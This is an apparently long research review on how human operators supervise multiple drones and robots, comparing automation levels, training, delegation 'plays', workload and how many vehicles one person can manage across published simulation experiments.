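An older simulation, MAUVE, had no planner to assign the vehicles. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people use it to supervise four drones that flew themselves along prepared routes. Each drone had to strike its targets within fixed time windows, because friendly forces might be in the area at other times. Participants had to keep the schedule workable as conditions changed. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time, so a strike lasting hours took 30 minutes.

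The researchers compared four kinds of decision support, with only three participants using each:

| Support | What the operator received |
|---|---|
| Manual | A table of arrival times, deadlines and next actions |
| Passive | The same information on a colored timeline |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them |
| Super-active | The timeline, with software that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it |

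Every participant flew one mission with 7 unexpected events, an average of one every 4.3 minutes, and another with 13, an average of one every 2.3 minutes. The events included new threats, new targets and equipment failures. In the busier mission, some came in groups of two or three within a minute, which left participants little time to recover.

Scores were significantly lower with 13 events than with 7. The type of support made no detectable difference with 7 events, but with 13 the participants who had active support scored significantly lower than the others. This is weak evidence that the best type of support depends on tempo, because the interaction between support and the number of events was not significant and, with only three people in a group, one weak performer could have pulled down the average.

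### Fixing tomorrow's problem during today's emergency

The researchers had expected active support to help. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changing a target's deadline. The operator then had to ask commanders for a delay. They almost always agreed if asked at least 15 minutes ahead but always refused at the last moment, so asking early was sensible in itself.

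Under pressure, participants with active support kept requesting delays to perfect the whole schedule and neglected the drones' immediate needs. They treated conflicts predicted 15 minutes ahead and those due in five as equally certain. The suggestions also dealt with only one conflict at a time, so a participant who followed the advice and moved a deadline could create another conflict to solve later.

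The software left participants free to decide, but it drew their attention to more decisions than they had time to make. This danger is different from choosing the wrong level of automation. A display that showed distant predictions faintly, or hid them during emergencies, might have kept the benefit of planning ahead without encouraging people to do it at the wrong time.

Overloaded participants coped in different ways. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six targets. These are individual cases, but they resemble the behavior of Goodrich and colleagues' busiest participants, who guided some robots and ignored others.

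Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, divided the time that drones spent waiting by cause. Most of it occurred because the operator had not realized that a drone needed help, rather than because the operator was busy with another drone or slow to give a command. Even a very fast interface might therefore not have helped the drone that was left circling. The researchers concluded that the need to stay aware of events will limit how many vehicles one person can supervise.

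### Vetoing an attack in time

With super-active support, participants had up to 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing action. Judging by their answers to questions during the mission, they understood current events better than the other groups did, probably because they had less to do. But they were no better at anticipating what would happen next, and they allowed more strikes on wrong targets than participants with passive or active support. In these cases, the drone destroyed a target after commanders had announced in the chat window that it was no longer on the list.

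Cummings and Mitchell see this as evidence that participants showed automation bias by letting the software fire without checking its actions against the latest orders. The explanation is reasonable, but participants with manual support, who armed and fired the weapons themselves, also made more of these errors than the passive and active groups, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

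Tempo had a clearer effect. Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in roughly 36 opportunities in the missions with 13 events, and one in roughly 24 opportunities in the missions with 7 events. Busy participants may have missed the messages. Recording whether participants had read the message before each wrong strike would help separate the explanations, since someone who never saw the order had no reason to use the veto.

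## Training, experience and the judgment of trained operators

Many participants in these experiments were students or other beginners with at most a few hours of practice. In the MIT simulations, people with video game experience tended to use the planner differently from others. Professional operators with months of practice might therefore have produced different results.

Practice teaches an operator at least three things: how to work the controls, such as the weapons menu in MUSIM, what each play will do once it starts, and when to abandon a play for a different one or for manual control. That last judgment probably takes longest to learn, because operators learn it when plays go wrong, which seldom happens with well-designed plays.

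More practice could change the results in either direction. Beginners are slow with waypoints and menus, which makes plays look better by comparison than they would with experts. But beginners don't know when a play is about to fail, which may make flexible control look worse than it would with experts. An experiment with only beginners cannot show which effect is larger. Comparing pilots with non-pilots is more informative, although the two groups may also differ in age and temperament. The most direct method is to give different training to randomly chosen groups.

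### Pilots and non-pilots supervising one drone

In *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Williams (2012) compared 16 pilots with 16 people who had never flown. The pilots had 73 to 3,000 hours of flight experience. Each participant supervised one simulated drone for about 40 minutes. Half of each group set the drone's heading and altitude by clicking buttons, which Williams called manual control. The others watched it follow waypoints automatically. In RoboFlag, however, sending a robot to waypoints counts as manual control.

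The engine or the heading control failed four times during the flight, and participants had to press a recovery button each time. The level of automation had no significant effect on responses to engine failures or on how well participants watched for other aircraft, although Williams had expected those with automatic control to become complacent and respond more slowly. Participants with automatic control felt less time pressure.

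Williams suggested that the flight may have been too short or the task too simple for complacency to appear, but noted that other researchers had observed it after only 20 minutes. The task's simplicity seems the better explanation, since Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to competing work, and these participants had little else to do.

The experiment could also have missed a real effect. Only four participants failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds, and all four were in the half of the sample that had no engine noise or audible alarm. Even if three of these four had been using automatic control, the difference between 3 of 16 and 1 of 16 would not have been statistically significant.

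Under manual control, pilots kept significantly closer to the planned route than non-pilots did. The drone started about three degrees off course. Every pilot corrected this, but several non-pilots never did. Both groups had learned to use the same buttons, and Williams doubted that only the pilots had noticed the drift. The pilots may have been more likely to judge that it required action.

Three of the eight pilots without an audible alarm also pressed the recovery button for a heading failure before the visual warning appeared. No non-pilot did, nor did any pilot with an alarm. Some participants in both groups had evidently noticed the failure but waited for the warning with the cursor over the button, so they noticed it sooner than their response times suggest.

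The pilots' precision sometimes caused problems. One pilot zoomed in on the map to follow the route more closely and missed an approaching aircraft. An operator controlling several drones would have more to monitor and so could miss more.

A smaller comparison found no effect of experience. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, recruited eight flight students, eight air traffic control students and eight students of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Participants checked a drone's photographs for threats, which software had already marked with 80 percent reliability. The software either waited for the participant to accept or reject its choices, or went ahead after 15 seconds unless the participant stepped in.

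Reynolds had expected the flight students to be more accurate and the air traffic control students to be faster, but found no significant differences in performance, workload or situation awareness. But with eight people in each group, a difference between two groups had to be at least about 1.5 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The participants were students with an average age of 22, so the experiment provides little evidence about professionals.

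### Gamers, pilots and confidence

An operator deciding whether to leave a play has to judge how reliable that decision is. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017), in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*, studied this judgment in video game players, private pilots and professional pilots. Sixty participants made 21 decisions during a simulated cargo flight, at three levels of danger. They either relied on the automation or intervened manually, and rated their confidence.

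The researchers examined whether people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. In an invented example, two operators each make 14 correct decisions out of 21. The first is 90 percent sure of the correct decisions and 50 percent sure of the wrong ones, while the second is 80 percent sure of every decision. Only the first can use their confidence to judge when to stop and check.

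Wheatcroft and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy both declined as danger increased. The relationship between the two also weakened, except among gamers, for whom it stayed positive and steady at every level of danger. Gamers were about as confident as professional pilots but less overconfident. The researchers concluded that gamers could be a useful source of drone operators.

These gamers were not typical, however. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Could Video Gamers Make Better Drone Pilots*, they had experience with flight simulation, which may have helped them more than gaming in general. The result is consistent with Clare's finding that frequent gamers trusted the MIT planner too much, because people can judge their own decisions well and still expect too much of a particular program.

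Participants in every group were more confident when they left a decision to the automation than when they intervened. This could make it harder for operators to abandon a failing play, since they have to choose the option they feel less sure about. But their lower confidence may have been justified if they intervened mainly in the harder cases.

### When extra training did not help

At Duke University, Cummings and colleagues varied the training itself. Duke University's *Experimental Overview* describes a plan for 36 participants in three groups, who learned to fly a drone with a tablet computer. Manual control meant steering continuously with two on-screen joysticks, and supervisory control meant placing waypoints on a map. The payments reflected how long the training took:

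| Training | Control in the test mission | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Joysticks | Joysticks | $40 |
| Joysticks and waypoints | Waypoints | $50 |
| Waypoints | Waypoints | $25 |

In the test mission, participants flew a drone through a nuclear plant damaged by an earthquake, read a control panel near the reactor and brought the drone back. After they read the panel, they heard an explosion and could no longer return by the same route. The researchers predicted that people who had learned both methods would do better after this surprise than people who had learned only waypoints.

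The result was the opposite of that prediction. Kim (2018), in *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy*, reports that the group trained on both methods performed unexpectedly poorly, and suggests that extra training can degrade skills people already have. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, in *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, analyzed the participants' strategies with hidden Markov models, which infer an underlying strategy from visible actions, such as placing a waypoint, and estimate how likely a person is to switch from one strategy to another. People trained on both methods were worse at choosing the right action at the right time than people trained only on waypoints.

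Joystick habits may have interfered with planning by waypoints, because a joystick pilot can correct the drone's course while flying, but someone using waypoints has to plan the path in advance. The group with both kinds of training also had the longest preparation, so its members may instead have been tired. Giving the waypoint group an equally long course, with the extra time spent on waypoints, would separate these explanations.

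The groups were also small. Zhou and colleagues found that people tended to complete the mission more often with waypoints than with joysticks, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 12 people in each group, if 10 succeeded in one group, the difference would be significant by Fisher's exact test only if 4 or fewer succeeded in the other.

The emergency lesson makes the result more surprising. According to Duke University's *Training Overview*, the lesson covered possible problems, the limits of the drone's autonomy and how to avoid obstacles using the camera. The course plan marks it as not applicable to the group that learned only waypoints. So the group trained on both methods had also learned more about when the automation might fail, but apparently did not benefit from it.

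This is not strong evidence against teaching manual control to operators who use plays. Participants trained on both methods could not switch to the joysticks during the test, so they had no chance to use their manual skill when the route changed. In the 2010 MUSIM experiment, by contrast, operators could take manual control when the plays did not suit an event.

Another experiment found that training increased errors when software did part of the job. Cummings, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements*, had people search for targets with a drone, with or without training in basic skills. At the lowest level of autonomy, people searched the images themselves, while at the highest, software proposed a target and was occasionally wrong. The training did not affect search time, but beginners who had both the training and the automated search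 misclassified more targets.

The researchers saw this as a possible sign of automation bias. Perhaps the training made beginners more comfortable with the system without teaching them to recognize its mistakes. More experienced operators made significantly fewer misclassifications when the software was wrong, as one would expect if experience teaches people when to overrule it. However, researchers can assign training but not years of experience, so the experienced operators may have differed from the beginners in other ways.

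Neither experiment followed operators as they used the same plays over weeks or months. Doing so would be the best way to find out whether experience makes them better at leaving a play or merely more used to relying on it.

### What drone operators thought of FLEX-IT

Designers also ask experienced people to judge interfaces. The Air Force's FLEX-IT (Flexible Levels of Execution-Interface Technologies) is a prototype that lets an operator switch between flying with a stick and throttle and calling a play by voice. Christopher Miller, who developed the playbook idea, helped design it.

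Nineteen drone operators viewed storyboards and a demonstration of FLEX-IT. Ruff and Calhoun report that the operators' ratings and comments were favorable, particularly about how easily an operator could take control and give it back. The designers then extended the interface to several aircraft and had pilots and gamers use it in 90-minute sessions while thinking aloud. These participants also found it promising but wanted it to be more flexible and easier to use. The 19 operators had not necessarily missed these problems, because the later version was more complex.

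The team also timed the "noodle", an intermediate form of control. The operator uses the stick and throttle to bend a line that extends from the nose of the aircraft's symbol on the map, and the aircraft then follows that line. Drawing a path typically took less than a minute, and the researchers estimated that this would save 90 percent of the operator's attention time compared with flying the path by hand.

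At that rate, a path that takes one minute to draw would take ten minutes to fly. The estimate assumes the operator can ignore the aircraft for the other nine. An operator who has to watch for threats or check that the path still makes sense will save less time. The timings show that people can work the control quickly, but not that they will notice when a path needs changing.

### A fighter cockpit and a fleet of uncrewed boats

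In two projects published in 2026, researchers asked military professionals about delegation where mistakes could have severe consequences. In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) at the German Aerospace Center worked with fighter pilots to design an interface for managing several drones from a cockpit. The pilot sets objectives and priorities, while planning software proposes what each aircraft should do. If a new missile site makes the current plan too dangerous, the pilot can compare two alternatives side by side and choose or adapt one.

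The display gives each plan an expected success rate and breaks it down into compliance with the mission's objectives and level of risk. In one example, 60 percent compliance and 80 percent risk give a success rate of 40 percent. These figures fit a simple average of compliance and safety (100 percent minus risk), since (60 + 20) / 2 = 40. If the software calculates the rate this way, a plan with 80 percent compliance and 100 percent risk would also score 40 percent, although a pilot might consider the two plans very different. Pilots can open more detailed displays, but they need time and a reason to do so.

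Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated the complete interface with fighter pilots. In earlier simulations, airline and drone pilots using displays of the same general design had accurately identified abnormal system states. Those results support using colored icons to draw attention to a problem, but they may not apply to the different task of choosing between two strike plans.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Netherlands, compared ways of commanding a fleet of uncrewed boats. With task delegation, software proposed tasks for the operator to choose from and proceeded by itself if the operator did not choose in time. With goal delegation, the operator set goals and the software started on the option it ranked highest, which the operator could stop only after it had begun.

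Two naval experts tried both interfaces in a scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat. They had no clear preference and saw strengths in each. The researchers then designed a mixed version, in which the software gathers and interprets information largely by itself, proposes actions for the operator to choose from, and carries out routine maneuvers without the operator's approval. Two more experts evaluated this version. Van Tuijn and colleagues concluded that experts preferred different levels of automation for different steps and situations.

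That is a reasonable basis for a design, but it comes from four people. As the paper describes it, different experts judged the mixed version and the two original ones, so nobody compared all three. The design also needs to settle who authorizes dangerous actions. The paper says in one place that the software will carry them out only after human approval, but in another that they can also go ahead when the time for a veto runs out. An operator could therefore permit an attack by being too busy to stop it.

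### Why approval is not evidence of performance

Mixed levels of automation slowed operators down in the ALOA experiments, which is a reason to test the naval design before relying on the experts' judgment. An expert may be right that each step calls for a different level of automation and still work more slowly when the levels are mixed. Van Tuijn and colleagues also list confusion about who is in control as a disadvantage of their design.

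People can also misjudge interfaces they have used, as participants in the 2018 MUSIM experiment did when they rated the camera tools as highly as the plays. Someone watching a demonstration has even less evidence to judge by, because they have to imagine how they would cope with several drones and an urgent radio call.

Preferences may also vary with personality, as they did in ALOA, so two-expert panels with the same training could reach different conclusions.

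Professionals can better judge whether a play matches a real procedure and what information a commander would need before approving an attack. Student participants lack this knowledge, and a simulation designed without it may measure performance on the wrong task. The researchers could test the mixed interface by having naval operators use all three versions in varied order, introducing a threat that the software misinterprets, and counting how often the operators correct the error in time.

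## The workload of choosing how to delegate

Choosing how to delegate seems to be work in itself. RoboFlag operators slowed down when they changed tactics, and ALOA operators were slightly slower with photographs when they set the level of automation themselves. Furukawa's simulation assumed that decisions take longer when there are more options. But none of this work separates the effort of choosing from the effort of the watching, remembering and clicking that accompany it. Following a single order from start to finish makes it easier to see what takes up the operator's time.

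### Six steps in one order

Suppose four drones are watching a road and one loses sight of a truck. The operator has to notice, compare possible responses (such as a new patrol, a search or steering by hand), choose which drones to use, and give the command. The operator then has to check that the drones are doing something useful, and recover if they are not.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) divide the work similarly. Their interaction time covers understanding a robot's situation, deciding what to tell it and entering the instruction. They separately count the time an operator takes to decide which robot to deal with. In their simulator, a warning appeared beside the button for any robot that needed a new task, which should shorten the time spent choosing a robot but not the later steps.

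More options and larger commands affect the steps differently. The entries below follow from what each step involves, not from measured times:

| Step | Effect of more options | Effect of larger commands |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the need | Little | Needs arise less often |
| Compare options | Slower | One comparison covers more work |
| Choose vehicles | Slower if any group is allowed | Faster if software picks the vehicles |
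| Give the command | Slower if the menus get longer | One order replaces several |
| Check the result | Little | Each order leaves more to check |
| Recover from failure | Faster if one option suits the new situation | Slower, because there is more to undo |

An operator who can send an order to any group of robots has 15 possible groups to choose from with four robots and 255 with eight. That is too many to consider one by one, so operators presumably use a shortcut, such as sending the nearest robots, and the shortcut will sometimes be wrong. Choosing settings for each stage of a mission also creates many combinations. If an operator chose one of Miller's seven grades of authority separately for each of four stages (launching a drone, flying it to the target, photographing the target and finishing the mission), there would be 2,401 combinations.

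Large commands also save little if the operator checks everything afterwards. Miller argues that delegation reduces workload only when the supervisor hands over some authority to make decisions. In a hypothetical example, an operator spends 4 seconds on each of eight waypoints, or 32 seconds in total, but needs only 6 seconds to order a play that generates the same route. If the operator then inspects each waypoint for 3 seconds, the total time with the play rises to 30 seconds, a saving of 2 seconds.

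### An autopilot that nobody used as intended

An operator can have good reason to ignore automation that works. In *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kirlik (1991) studied a simulation in which one person flew a scout helicopter over partly wooded country, looking for cargo and enemy craft. The same person also typed commands for four friendly helicopters. The scout coasted to a stop whenever the pilot turned away to type. An autopilot could fly it to points on the map and avoid the trees, but it flew at no more than 75 percent of the top manual speed and burned more fuel. The experimenters therefore expected pilots to fly by hand and switch on the autopilot while they typed.

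Of the five people who flew alone, two used the autopilot almost all the time and one almost never. The other two used it some of the time, but were no more likely to do so when they were typing. Setting it up took 5 to 10 seconds, because the pilot had to place a cursor on the map and press buttons, while most typing took only 5 to 15 seconds. Some commands were also urgent, and a delay made the pilot more likely to lose a friendly helicopter.

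Kirlik used a Markov decision process to find out when switching would be worthwhile. In this type of model, a system moves between a few states, the operator takes an action in each, and the analyst looks for the set of actions that earns the most in the long run. Kirlik's model had four states: manual or automatic flight, with or without typing to do. The autopilot earned one point per second. Manual flight earned more or less than that, depending on the pilot's skill, but nothing while the pilot was typing. Setting up the autopilot also earned nothing, and could incur a penalty for each second that it delayed the typing.

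Kirlik assumed an average of 40 seconds between typing sessions, 10 seconds of typing and 1 second to switch the autopilot off. For a pilot who flies 40 percent better than the autopilot, and with no penalty for delay, the average earnings per second are roughly:

always manual = (40 × 1.4) / 50 = 1.12

switching, with 1 second to set up = (40 × 1.4 + 10 × 1) / 52 = 1.27

switching, with 8 seconds to set up = (40 × 1.4 + 10 × 1) / 59 = 1.12

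These figures agree with the 1.1 and 1.3 points that Kirlik reports. The set-up time in the experiment averaged about 8 seconds, so such a pilot would have gained nothing by switching, even if the typing could be postponed. When the pilot lost five points for each second of delay, switching was worthwhile only if the set-up took a second or less.

The model therefore gives a good reason for using one method all the time. However, under the model a poor pilot should use the autopilot and a good one should fly manually, so without a measure of each pilot's skill, it can be used to justify almost any pilot's decision to stick to either method. Kirlik could not measure the penalty for delay precisely, and offered the model as an account of what a well-adapted operator would do, not of how the pilots decided. The pilots may have had less sound reasons for their choices. *A Framework of Automation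 Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) proposes that cognitive, social and motivational processes can all lead people to use an aid too little or too much.

*Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, the 1993 journal version of the analysis, explains that an aid removes some demands on the operator but creates others, because someone has to program it, switch it on and switch it off. This list omits the time the operator spends deciding whether to use the aid. Including that time would strengthen the case for sticking to one method, since a pilot who always flies by hand doesn't have to make that decision.

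### A break-even rule

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a single job. Delegating it saves the operator time if:

time saved > time to choose + time to check + (chance of failure × time to recover)

The time saved is the difference between doing the job by hand and ordering a play that works. Recovery includes finding out what went wrong and then doing the job by hand after all. The following figures are invented:

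| | Calm period | Busy period |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved if the play works | 40 s | 20 s |
| Time to choose | 6 s | 8 s |
| Time to check | 5 s | 5 s |
| Chance of failure × time to recover | 0.1 × 60 = 6 s | 0.3 × 40 = 12 s |
| Expected gain | 23 s | −5 s |

In this busy period, the situation changes so quickly that the play soon stops being useful. It saves less work and fails more often, and the operator takes longer to choose because more is happening. Placing the drone by hand saves the operator five seconds overall.

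But a busy period may only bring more jobs of the same kind as a calm one. Each play then still saves 23 seconds, and the saved time is more useful because the operator has other work to do. This may be why plays kept their advantage under the higher task load in the 2010 MUSIM experiment. Delegation stops being worthwhile at a fast tempo only if the tempo also shortens how long each order stays useful, makes plays less reliable or makes delay harmful.

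Delay matters because the operator spends time choosing before saving any. A six-second decision that saves 40 seconds of steering is no help if an intruder will reach the flag in three seconds. Kirlik's penalty for delay accounts for this, and the rule can include it by weighting the seconds before the order more heavily. If each second of choosing counted five times, the total time counted against the play in the calm period would rise from 17 to 41 seconds, and the play would no longer be worth ordering.

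### How many vehicles one person can serve

An operator with several vehicles pays the cost of choosing again and again. Crandall and colleagues estimate the largest possible team from two quantities. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its expected performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to it to restore its performance. While one robot runs unattended, the operator can serve others, so the maximum, which researchers call fan-out, is:

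number of vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Plays should raise this number because a vehicle that is running a play can look after itself for longer. But the time spent choosing the play is part of the interaction time, as these invented figures show:

| Control | Neglect time | Interaction time | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 20 s | 5 s | 5 |
| Plays, with a quick choice | 60 s | 10 s | 7 |
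| Plays, with 5 seconds more to choose | 60 s | 15 s | 5 |

Adding five seconds to each order eliminates the whole advantage of plays, even though each vehicle still runs unattended three times as long as it does with waypoints. The added time would hardly matter if each interaction already took a minute.

Thinking for longer can also produce a better order, and Crandall and Cummings warn that short interactions are not always the most efficient. In the example, the slower operator could still serve seven vehicles if the extra thought led to orders that kept each vehicle useful for 90 seconds instead of 60. Neglect time has to grow in the same proportion as interaction time, and a 50% increase is a lot to expect from five seconds' thought.

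The formula gives a generous upper limit on the number of vehicles one person can handle, because it assumes that the vehicles are alike, work independently and never need help at inconvenient moments. In a mixed team, every vehicle must be able to wait while the operator attends to all the others, so one that needs attention every 20 seconds can make the team unmanageable even if the rest could wait for several minutes. Requiring better performance also lowers the limit, because a higher threshold shortens the neglect time.

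An operator at the limit would also be busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly when operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying within 70 percent would reduce the limit in the example from seven vehicles to four, or from five to three when choices are slow.

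Cummings and Mitchell also revised the formula to include the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator:

number of vehicles = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the busier mission of the MAUVE experiment, including the waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones an operator could control by 36 percent for participants whose software armed and fired the weapons itself, and by up to 67 percent for participants with other kinds of support. These percentages are rough because each group had only three people. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not realized that they needed help, compared with 35 seconds because the operator was dealing with another drone. After selecting a drone, operators spent an average of 82 seconds working out and giving solutions.

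On these figures, noticing problems seems to matter far more than choosing between responses. But Cummings and Mitchell inferred what operators were doing from their use of the mouse and controls. If a drone needed help and the operator was not using them, they recorded a loss of situation awareness. They would have recorded the same for an operator who was weighing up what to do and had not yet selected a drone, so operators may have spent some of the 264 seconds choosing. Cummings and Mitchell also could not separate the time operators took to reorient themselves from the rest of the interaction, and suggested that physiological measurements might help.

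### What average ratings leave out

Flexible delegation can make most of a mission easier and a few moments much harder, and a single workload rating combines the two. Suppose that mental demand under manual control stays at 50 out of 100. With plays it is 45 for nine-tenths of the mission, but 95 while the operator is choosing what to do (the figures are invented):

average demand with plays = 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 95 = 50

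An operator using plays has moments with almost no attention to spare for a radio call, and these will tend to come when something has just gone wrong. Even a perfectly accurate average of workload would not reveal them, because it would be the same for both interfaces.

Workload ratings can also stay level because operators limit their own workload. Kirlik points out that people manage their use of automation to keep both workload and performance acceptable. A hurried operator may repeat the last play without considering any others. This takes little effort, so the workload rating need not rise, even when the play is a poor choice. An experimenter who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the extra options had no drawbacks.

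An increase in one kind of demand can also offset a decrease in another, as may have happened in the HORUS ratings. In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) compared two aids for remote vehicle operators. Operators given auditory alerts performed better and worried less than those given driving automation, but they reported more time pressure and effort.

A well-timed secondary task would be a more sensitive test. For example, an experimenter could sound a call sign just as the operator opens the menu of plays, and compare the operator's response with those at less busy moments.

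### Workload, unpredictability and competence

Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off among competence, workload and predictability that limits what any remedy can achieve. Competence here means how well the operator and the automation together can handle the range of situations they meet. Making a system more competent usually gives it more ways to behave, and either the operator or the software must choose among them. In the summary given by *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming*, the operator's workload rises if the operator chooses, and the system becomes less predictable if the software does.

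In the farm-track example, designers could add a play for following a truck across open country. The operator would then have to decide when to use it. If the software decided instead, the operator might find a drone over the fields and not know why. Leaving the play out avoids both problems, but then no play can follow the truck. Better design, such as making each play's purpose obvious, can ease this trade-off but is unlikely to remove it.

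### Fewer options, defaults and advance plans

Kirlik's model suggests that making commands quicker to enter would help without reducing competence or predictability. Cutting the set-up time from more than seven seconds to one would have improved the overall result by about 13 percent for a pilot who flew 40 percent better than the autopilot. The operator would still have to decide on the command, however.

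Removing options should make each decision faster, but it can also create more decisions. In the MIT experiment with adjustable goals, operators who could select only one objective at a time changed their selection more than twice as often as those who could combine several. Which options remain also matters, since the three MUSIM camera tools made participants' results worse and the three plays did not.

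A less restrictive approach is to hide options only while they are irrelevant. Miller describes a playbook prototype whose menu lists only the optional subtasks that are feasible at the time. Miller says it is challenging to make playbooks adapt to events during a mission, for instance by omitting the takeoff from a new mission when the drone is already in the air.

Defaults let operators skip a decision while keeping the option to make it. An operator using a playbook can leave the choice of aircraft to the planner and avoid comparing groups of vehicles. But people tend to keep a default whether or not it suits them, as many MIT operators did with the dial that set the interval between prompts. Defaults also don't reduce checking, since an operator who lets the planner pick a drone may still want to know whether the choice was sensible.

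Operators have more time to choose how to delegate before a mission than during it. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming* recommends software that lets them decide in advance what to automate under specified conditions. For instance, the operator of the four drones could decide before takeoff that the nearest drone should follow any truck that leaves the road. The paper's example is the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for Army helicopter pilots that passed simulator and flight tests. Those tests show that such software can work in a real aircraft, but not how much decision time it saves.

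Advance plans cover only the events someone foresaw, and an operator who forgets the arrangement will be as surprised as if the software had acted on its own. Miller's alternative is to state a policy, which sets priorities instead of a fixed response to each event. In one project, commanders' priorities determined which messages got space on a battlefield communications network. A policy can apply to situations nobody foresaw, but the operator may find it harder to predict what the software will do in them.

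### Letting the system set the level

If software sets the level of automation, the operator no longer has to choose it but may lose track of it, as Ruff and Calhoun warned. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming* cites Billings and Woods (1994), who warned that operators may be unable to predict a system that adapts itself. It adds that people who take pride in their manual skill may refuse to let a computer decide when they can use that skill. Several simulations have found that adaptive automation does not harm situation awareness, but according to the paper, it is doubtful whether this would hold in practice.

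Adaptive automation does not reliably reduce workload either. In Taylor's experiment, it reduced workload for operators who received auditory alerts but increased it for those who received driving automation. Taylor advises designers to identify which mental resources a task strains before deciding what to automate. A spoken warning may help a remote driver whose visual attention is strained, but driving automation may add work if the driver has to keep taking back control.

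## Where the experiments agree and where they differ

The experiments produced conflicting results on time and workload. RoboFlag missions lasted longer with plays than with manual control, while in MUSIM plays halved the time for some attacks. Plays lowered workload ratings in one MUSIM experiment and left them unchanged in another. In RoboFlag, workload ratings rose slightly when participants had manual control as well as plays. Much of the conflict arises because the experimenters compared different things, as the table shows. A dash marks a missing figure or result.

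| Experiment | Participants | Vehicles | Conditions compared | Source of surprise | Performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFlag, 2005, Experiment 2 | – | Up to 8 | Plays, manual control or both | Opposing team | Best with both | Slightly higher with both |
| RoboFlag, 2005, Experiment 3 | – | 4 or 8 | Eight flexible or restricted interfaces | Opposing team | Flexible interfaces better, but only with 4 robots | Higher with 8 robots, and with waypoints than with plays |
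| RoboFlag, 2006 | 12 | 4, 6 or 8 | Five interfaces, including plays only, manual only and free choice | Opposing team | Plays slower than manual control; free choice perhaps faster | – |
| MUSIM, 2009 | – | Several | Tools, scripts or plays | – | Fastest attacks with plays | Lowest with plays |
| MUSIM, 2010 | – | 3 | Three levels of delegation, at two task loads | One event that required manual control | Best with high-level plays plus manual control | – |
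| MUSIM, 2018 | 12, in pairs | 3 or 5 per pair | Manual control alone, with camera tools or with plays | Trucks that revealed a gun | Plays faster in the city, but not significantly better overall than manual control | No significant difference |
| Drone and ground vehicle, 2009 | 16 | 2 | No aid, fixed aid or adaptive aid | Icons that moved on the map | Best with adaptive aid | Lowest with adaptive aid |
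| ALOA, 2012 | – | Several | Software or operator sets the level | Changes on the display | Operators slightly better at noticing changes, slightly slower with photographs, when they set the level | – |
| MIT prompts, 2010 | – | 4 | Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds | Hidden targets | Worse with frequent prompts | Higher with frequent prompts |
| MIT objectives, 2012 | 30 | 4 | Goals fixed, chosen singly or combined | Hidden targets; new instructions in one mission | No significant difference overall | Little difference |
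| MAUVE | 12 | 4 | Four kinds of decision support | 7 or 13 unexpected events | Worse with 13 events | – |

The experiments agree most clearly that plays work best when the operator also has manual control. Participants did best with both in the second RoboFlag experiment of 2005 and the MUSIM experiment of 2010, and the RoboFlag study of 2006 weakly supports the same conclusion. The findings on workload are much less consistent.

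### Which factors the researchers varied

A pattern found by comparing two experiments is weaker evidence than an interaction found within one, because the two experiments also differ in their tasks, vehicles and participants. The next table shows which kind of evidence exists for each of five factors.

| Factor | Experiments that varied it along with the type of control or support | Result | Strength of the evidence |
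|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | MAUVE; perhaps RoboFlag, 2005, Experiment 1 | No significant interaction in MAUVE; RoboFlag result ambiguous | Mostly inferred across studies |
| Tempo | MUSIM, 2010; MAUVE | Plays with manual control best at both task loads; no significant interaction in MAUVE | Manipulated |
| Number of vehicles | RoboFlag, 2005, Experiment 3; MUSIM, 2018 | Advantage gone with 8 robots; no significant change between 3 and 5 aircraft | Manipulated |
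| Fit of the plays | MUSIM, 2010, with one badly fitting event | Fastest response with high-level plays plus manual control | Mostly inferred across studies |
| Training | Duke University, with one drone | Extra training in manual control did not help | Manipulated for one drone, inferred for teams |

Unpredictability is central to the case for flexible delegation, but the evidence about it is among the weakest. MAUVE appears twice in the table because its busier mission had both more surprises and less time between them. Either could explain lower scores in that mission. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the number of events constant and announcing half of them in advance.

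The MIT experiment with prompts isolated tempo better, but it is missing from the table because it did not compare types of control.

### Why plays lost in RoboFlag and won in MUSIM

A RoboFlag operator can send a robot somewhere by clicking on the map. In the 2009 MUSIM experiment, an attack took six steps without scripts or plays and two steps with a play. Plays could therefore save operators much more manual work in MUSIM than in RoboFlag.

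The 2018 experiment supports this explanation, because the same plays saved time in the city, where attacking by hand was hard, but made no significant difference on the open road, where it was easier.

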